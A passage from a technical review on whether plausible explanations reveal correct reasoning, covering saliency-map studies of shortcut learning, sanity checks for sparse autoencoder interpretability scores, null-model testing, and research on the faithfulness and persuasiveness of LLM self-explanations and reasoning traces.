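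*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests were unfair. Many test questions concern something missing from the visual information the network receives, so it cannot focus on the right region. The marks were also unreliable, because the usual way of matching them to objects in the picture selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, only about 2.6 of them relevant. Better marks might reveal a benefit that the earlier tests missed. But errors of this size would also affect any localisation score that relies on the same marks.

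*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) did find a benefit from human marks that random ones could not reproduce. Its method combines several goals, such as making the network answer correctly when it sees only the important regions and be unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones. The method improved accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, by up to 4.7 percentage points on the unfamiliar data of one benchmark. Predictions were more accurate when explanations were plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible and unfaithful. A map that agrees with human marks is therefore a good sign only if it also describes the network correctly.

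Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of correct reasoning could predict a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data. Such a prediction would help a developer choose between two networks with the same test score. The measures included how often the network answered correctly from the important regions alone, and how little its answers changed when the unimportant regions changed. None of them was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy. These measures are more demanding than a glance at a heatmap because they depend on what the network does when parts of the picture are missing.

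The strongest evidence that a heatmap in the right place indicates correct reasoning comes from *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), which reports a strong general correlation between accurate attention and correct answers. In the networks it studied, attention controls which parts of the picture contribute to the answer. Replacing the network's attention with random attention lowered accuracy by 7.39%, while replacing it with the correct attention raised accuracy by 8.00%. Giving a network the right evidence therefore helps, but a network whose map looks right may still use that evidence badly. The paper describes cases in which attention and answers disagree, partly because a network can often guess the answer from the wording of the question.

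A more recent method, ALIGN, doesn't need people to mark the relevant regions of each image. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to find the regions that matter for the task, and trained the classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps highlighted those regions. They trained on each of four photograph collections in turn and tested on the other three. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight of the 12 tests and less accurate in four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training, but the individual differences ranged from a gain of 6.6 percentage points to a loss of 7.6. Part of the average gain may come from other features of the method, such as training on blends of two images.

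The quality of the masks affected accuracy. When Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with masks from a general-purpose program for outlining objects, accuracy on familiar photographs in all four collections was 0.1 to 2.7 points lower than with no masks.

### Accurate networks with badly placed maps

Larger networks are often more accurate, so if accuracy came from relying on the right part of an image, their maps should also be better at highlighting that part. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested this with 11 networks from three families, the largest of which had over 300 million weights. The study used X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of cats and dogs, and X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. It made maps for each network with five methods,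 including raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

One localisation score is the share of a map's $K$ strongest pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. If the strongest pixels were scattered at random, the expected score would equal the share of the image that the mask covers, which gives a baseline for each dataset.

| Dataset | Score expected by chance | Scores across networks and methods | AUC across networks |
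|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18% | 20–38% | 0.98–1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 30% | 29–46% | 0.85–1.00 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% | 0.77–0.87 |

Even networks that classified almost every image correctly produced saliency maps that were only moderately better placed than random ones. For pneumothorax, the scores were close to zero, though the masks are so small that a random map would score no higher.

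Size made no consistent difference. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes, using this score and a second one. The largest network in a family did best in only 11 comparisons, a smaller network matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

The most accurate network did not always have the best-placed maps. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the network with the lowest AUC had the highest Grad-CAM score, 35%, although its training had not converged. For pneumothorax, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.77 and one first trained on ImageNet had 0.87, but both had a Grad-CAM score of 1.7%. On the cats and dogs, however, the ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet had a near-perfect AUC and the best-placed Grad-CAM maps.

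Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax networks may rely on evidence outside the marked regions, and they recommend checking localisation as well as accuracy before clinical use. A low localisation score is a good reason to investigate, because the network might, for instance, have learned to recognise the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. But they tested every network on images from the collection it had been trained on, so they could not tell whether the networks with better-placed maps would do better elsewhere, a question they list as future work.

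### What a location leaves out

As the doctors and nurses showed, a network can look in the right place and still use the wrong evidence. Suppose a network's score depends only on the pixels $x_M$ inside the mask, so that $S(x)=g(x_M)$ for some function $g$. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=0 \quad\text{for every pixel } i \text{ outside } M$$

This holds whatever $g$ is. One network might recognise the shape of a fox's head, while another measures how orange the pixels are. Both maps would lie entirely on the fox, but the second network would mistake a ginger cat for a fox and fail to recognise a white Arctic fox.

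A shortcut can also span the whole image. In the pneumonia data, the average images of sick and healthy patients differed strongly in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, because the X-rays had passed through most of the sick patients in one direction. A network that looked only at the lungs could still learn to detect that direction. Viviano and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation for their results, since their methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the mask.

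In other cases, useful evidence lies outside the mask. A network might detect a collapsed lung partly by comparing it with the healthy one, but the mask covers only the collapsed part. The map would then get a low localisation score even though the comparison is sensible, just as it would if the network had relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray.

The highlighted location can also change from one input to the next. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, an explanation method gave the word "memorable" a high score, 0.48, and the word "for" a score close to zero. This looked reasonable, but the pattern it suggested, that the network relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for", rarely held. Words more positive than "memorable" reached a score of 0.48 only 3.1%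 of the time, and more than a third of words like "for" had scores that were not negligible. A single heatmap that highlights a fox could be just as unrepresentative.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Some shortcuts have a clear location, and a heatmap can expose them if someone looks at the right image and recognises the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) described an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

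To study such cases, the researchers added a signal to the training images of one class in each of three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signal was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if it switched to the class with the signal more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

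When the images contained the tag, the maps of networks that relied on it usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. No method worked reliably for the blurred background. A map can highlight the background, but a viewer cannot tell from it that the network is relying on the blur.

An engineer may also have only images without the tag. On these images, Guided Backpropagation gave very similar maps for normal networks and networks that relied on the tag, with a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays. For the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39. But the engineer would need a normal network for comparison to see that the maps differ, and the maps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

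The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's raw gradient map had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag-only map, higher than the 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. The measure may partly explain this, since the ideal map is blank except for the tag and any map with large blank areas will resemble it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Whether or not they had been warned, people gave the flawed network a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among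 people who had been warned and saw results from TCAV. That method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has chosen in advance, so someone who doesn't suspect the tag would not test for it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. Using simple drawn shapes, they trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84–90% of the time on images from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut, so a shortcut can leave traces in a heatmap even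 when it is absent from the image.

This finding supports analyzing heatmaps by computer, but it offers little to a developer who inspects them by eye. Cardozo and colleagues say the information is often imperceptible to people. The classifier also learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labeled as relying or not relying on one particular shortcut. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut to expect cannot prepare such examples.

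### Picking the tidiest of ten checkpoints

There may still be a weak link between how good a map looks and how well a network reasons. To see how much a developer could gain from it, suppose that training has produced ten checkpoints and the developer keeps the one with the tidiest maps. Write $T$ for a checkpoint's tidiness and $R$ for the quality of its reasoning, for example its accuracy on data where shortcuts fail. Measure both in standard deviations from the average checkpoint. If both follow a bell curve and have a linear relationship with correlation $\rho$, then

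$$R = \rho\,T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything about the reasoning that tidiness does not reveal. By picking the highest $T$, the developer selects for the first term, while $\varepsilon$ is still zero on average. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected gain in reasoning is therefore

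$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{chosen}}] = 0.2 \times 1.54 \approx 0.31$$

The chosen checkpoint will look much better than the average one but reason only slightly better. If the checkpoints' accuracy on new data has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the developer gains about 0.6 points. There is also a 38% chance that the tidiest checkpoint reasons worse than average. Comparing more checkpoints widens the gap between appearance and reasoning:

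| Number of checkpoints | Expected advantage in tidiness | Expected advantage in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the true figure probably varies between tasks and saliency methods. The calculation also treats the checkpoints as independent, but checkpoints from a single training run resemble one another, so there is less to gain from choosing between them.

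The gain turns negative if the correlation does, which can happen when shortcuts produce tidier maps than good evidence. A hospital's tag is small and compact, while a disease may be spread across a whole lung. Even if the correlation is positive overall, it can become negative once the developer considers only checkpoints with the same validation accuracy. Suppose that validation accuracy $A$ is the sum of good reasoning $R$ and reliance on a shortcut $S$, which vary independently and by the same amount. Suppose also that both make the maps tidier, but the shortcut does so more:

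$$A = R + S, \qquad T = 0.2R + 0.4S + \text{noise}$$

Across all checkpoints, the correlation between tidiness and reasoning is still 0.2. But among checkpoints with the same accuracy, $S$ equals $A - R$, and substituting this gives

$$T = 0.4A - 0.2R + \text{noise}$$

Since $A$ is now fixed, tidier maps go with worse reasoning. If the noise brings the overall standard deviation of $T$ to 1, the correlation within this group is −0.16, and the tidiest of ten equally accurate checkpoints is expected to reason 0.24 standard deviations worse than average. These numbers are invented, but the developer with the two foxes is in the same position because the two networks are about equally accurate.

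The correlation may also not hold when a developer trains a network to produce good-looking maps instead of choosing among finished networks. In the heart task without a shortcut, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. People can also build models whose maps look innocent whatever evidence the models use.

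## Readable features and explanations in language models

Developers who work with language models usually have no image to overlay with a heatmap, but they can get explanations in words. Some are lists of features found inside the model, with labels such as "legal terms". Others are the model's own account of how it reached an answer. Both can look as convincing as a clean saliency map, and both tempt developers in the same way to infer that a model with sensible explanations must reason sensibly.

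### How software finds and grades features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model stores more concepts than the list has entries. It gives each concept a direction in the space of possible lists, and only a few concepts are active at a time.

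A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the model's list $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few entries that remain:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse. Researchers call each entry $z_j$ a latent, and $d_j$ is its direction. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, so that one latent is active on text about foxes and another on legal terms.

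An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use other language models to label them. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "time-related expressions". A model then uses this description to predict which other passages activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score. A high score means that the description fits the latent, but not that the language model under study uses the latent.

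### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave these scores the same kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had given saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions of each:

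- a version in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals
- a version that kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model, and randomized the rest
- the model as it was before training began

As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the model received a different input for the word "fox" every time it occurred.

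The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations much better than the control's. A developer comparing models by average interpretability score could therefore have rated an untrained model about as highly as a trained one.

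The control suggests why. In a random model, "fox" still enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers transform it in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "fox" although the model has learned nothing about foxes. Heap and colleagues made the general point with a simplified model. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying it by any matrix of random weights $W$ gives

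$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\,\text{noise}$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same. The structure comes from the text, much as the outlines in some heatmaps come from the photograph. In small experiments, random networks with ReLUs also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and the researchers did not determine which effect matters more.

Two of their findings qualify the result. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored more clearly above the random ones, which fits earlier work on language models with a single layer. The features also differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

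$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "fox" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. But high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the control had high entropy too.

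In an online forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter wrote that interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, had accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a model has learned, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to find it. They tested only one family of models and used only one model to write the descriptions.

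### SAEs that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose correct features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on this data, each with 3,200 latents, enough in principle to find every direction.

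When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. A related design called BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67% of the variance. With so many directions in such a small space, many different combinations come close to any given point, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

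Nobody knows the correct features of real language models, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. Most of the work used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions stayed random and only the encoder was trained. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determined what each latent responded to, and only its threshold and direction could change. In the soft-frozen version, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

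Besides interpretability, the comparison covered three measures. Explained variance shows how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. Probing picks the latent most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests how well it classifies texts. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing copies some of the latents for one word into another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit meets these two requirements. The table shows the results for BatchTopK.

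| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded from this, and from scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, that their baselines match trained SAEs. The baseline scores are from whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs per version.

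The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $r$ that training is free to choose. If $u$ points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Gemma's lists have 2,304 entries, and in a space that large, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but their calculation doesn't rule out this partial match. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With no learned part at all, it was about 0.55.

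The editing test can do little to separate SAEs, because an edit that changes nothing still meets one of the two requirements and scores about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, another language model, one partly random SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The experiments show that good scores are weak evidence of correct features, but they don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs". Chanin audited the standard set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The other tests were also noisy and poor at telling SAEs apart, which is another possible reason why random and trained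 SAEs score alike.

Another defence is based on practical uses. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, mentions a paper that, according to its title, shows SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The paper replies to a different criticism, so it doesn't settle the value of interpretability scores. But steering has the advantage that researchers can check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

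### Testing a finding against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with interpretability methods that find explanations in random networks, and proposes testing every finding against null models.

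The test begins with a score $T$ for the finding, such as the accuracy with which a simple classifier can read the sentiment of a review from a model's activity. Researchers compute this score for the trained model, then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one and adds 1. If the trained model were just another random network, each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to have the highest score. Its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$, which is therefore the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks, this is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random network does as well as the trained model, the p-value doubles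 to 0.095. With 100 random networks the minimum is about 0.0099.

In one example, the researchers tried to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. Every layer did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random copies of the model. In another, they read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than their random counterparts. The trained layers had therefore added something, but much of what a classifier could read was already in the embeddings.

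The number of tests matters as much as it did for the salmon. BERT has 12 layers. If a researcher tests each one against 20 random networks, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

$$1 - \left(\frac{20}{21}\right)^{12} \approx 44\%$$

The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which requires at least 239 random networks. Testing all 73,728 latents of an SAE this way would require about 1.5 million random networks. Researchers would need a less strict correction, or could test a single summary score. Testing one score can still be slow when every random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics processor, so training 20 that way would take ten days.

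*The Dead Salmons* calls passing a test against random networks "a low bar". A low p-value means that the result is unlikely to come from random networks of the chosen kind (the null models), so the outcome depends on which kind is chosen. If the null models keep the trained embeddings, the test measures what the later layers add. If they don't, the embeddings alone may be enough to pass. A successful classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

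An explanation can even beat every random network and still be wrong, because a different explanation may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a tiny network in which two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off $B$ doesn't change the output, which suggests that only $A$ affects it, but switching off $A$ doesn't change the output either, so the same experiment supports $B$ equally well. To tell the explanations apart, researchers can set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which could not happen if only $B$ affected it, and the same test on $B$ shows that both units affect the output.

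A comparison with random networks is even less useful to a developer choosing between two checkpoints. Both checkpoints are trained, so both may pass this test easily, regardless of which one reasons better.

### Written explanations that persuade

A language model can also explain its answer in plain sentences. Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. Others justify the answer afterwards. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe such explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process works.

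Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. They asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve but not too hard to follow. Each participant saw eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

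| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that traces and justifications make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. People who saw a justification accepted 3.8 percentage points more wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error is around 10 points. The group without explanations had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47.3%. The group that saw arguments for and against had the lowest, at 40.9%,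 but that difference could also be due to chance.

In 83% of cases, people said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications after seeing R1's answers, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were less accurate when they found it helpful (55.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). However, they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

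*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of persuasion. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from two sets, all about everyday situations that people can judge without expert knowledge. For each question, they had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write arguments for and against the correct answer and one wrong answer. People then rated how plausible the answers were from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings. Compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments, a supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points in one set and 0.45 in the other.

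Supporting arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers doubt that it is obvious. Because different people gave the ratings without arguments, part of both shifts might reflect a difference between the groups. A comparison within the new ratings avoids this problem. In the first set, wrong answers averaged 2.81 with an argument in their favour and 1.85 with an argument against them.

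GPT-4o argued for answers that the researchers had assigned rather than explaining its own choices. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent argument can make a wrong answer more believable, but not how often real self-explanations do this. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite it alongside other work as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong, a claim that goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested.

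### When self-explanations are informative

Persuasive explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. They improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also made people more accurate and more confident in their predictions, and less inclined to assume that the model would repeat its original answer.

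Predicting a model's answers is different from judging whether they are right. An explanation that reveals a recurring fault in a model makes its answers easier to predict, but should also make a developer less willing to choose that model.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) separates plausibility from faithfulness more directly. The models had to explain a decision by editing the text so that their own decision would change, which researchers can check by giving the edited text back to the model. Larger models' edits changed the decision more often and increasingly targeted the evidence that people considered important, so across model sizes, more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful. However, a prompt that guided the models with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to human reasons but less faithful.

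### Readable reasoning and correct answers

Reasoning traces that people find easy to read are not necessarily the ones that help a model most. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared models trained on several kinds of trace. The long traces of DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy, but people rated them the hardest to follow and the least faithful-looking. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest to understand but improved accuracy the least. The content of a trace still matters. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training on correct traces did not necessarily improve a model's answers, but training on incorrect ones made them worse.

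It is also hard to tell from a trace which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the answer and tested whether that influence could be recovered from the text alone. It could be recovered reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when the answer was right. A developer reading a clear and correct solution may therefore be impressed by steps that had little influence on the answer.

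*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used school mathematics problems whose solutions a program could check step by step. For a model trained on valid traces, valid reasoning and correct answers nearly always occurred together on problems like those in its training data. On problems that needed more steps, they occurred together less often, and the mismatch grew as the problems got harder. In another experiment, researchers shuffled 10% of the tokens in part of each training trace. The resulting model was nearly as accurate, even on the harder problems, but none of its traces passed the check. An invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and the study didn't test whether the traces were faithful. Still, a developer who sees valid traces accompany correct answers on familiar problems can't assume that they will on harder ones.
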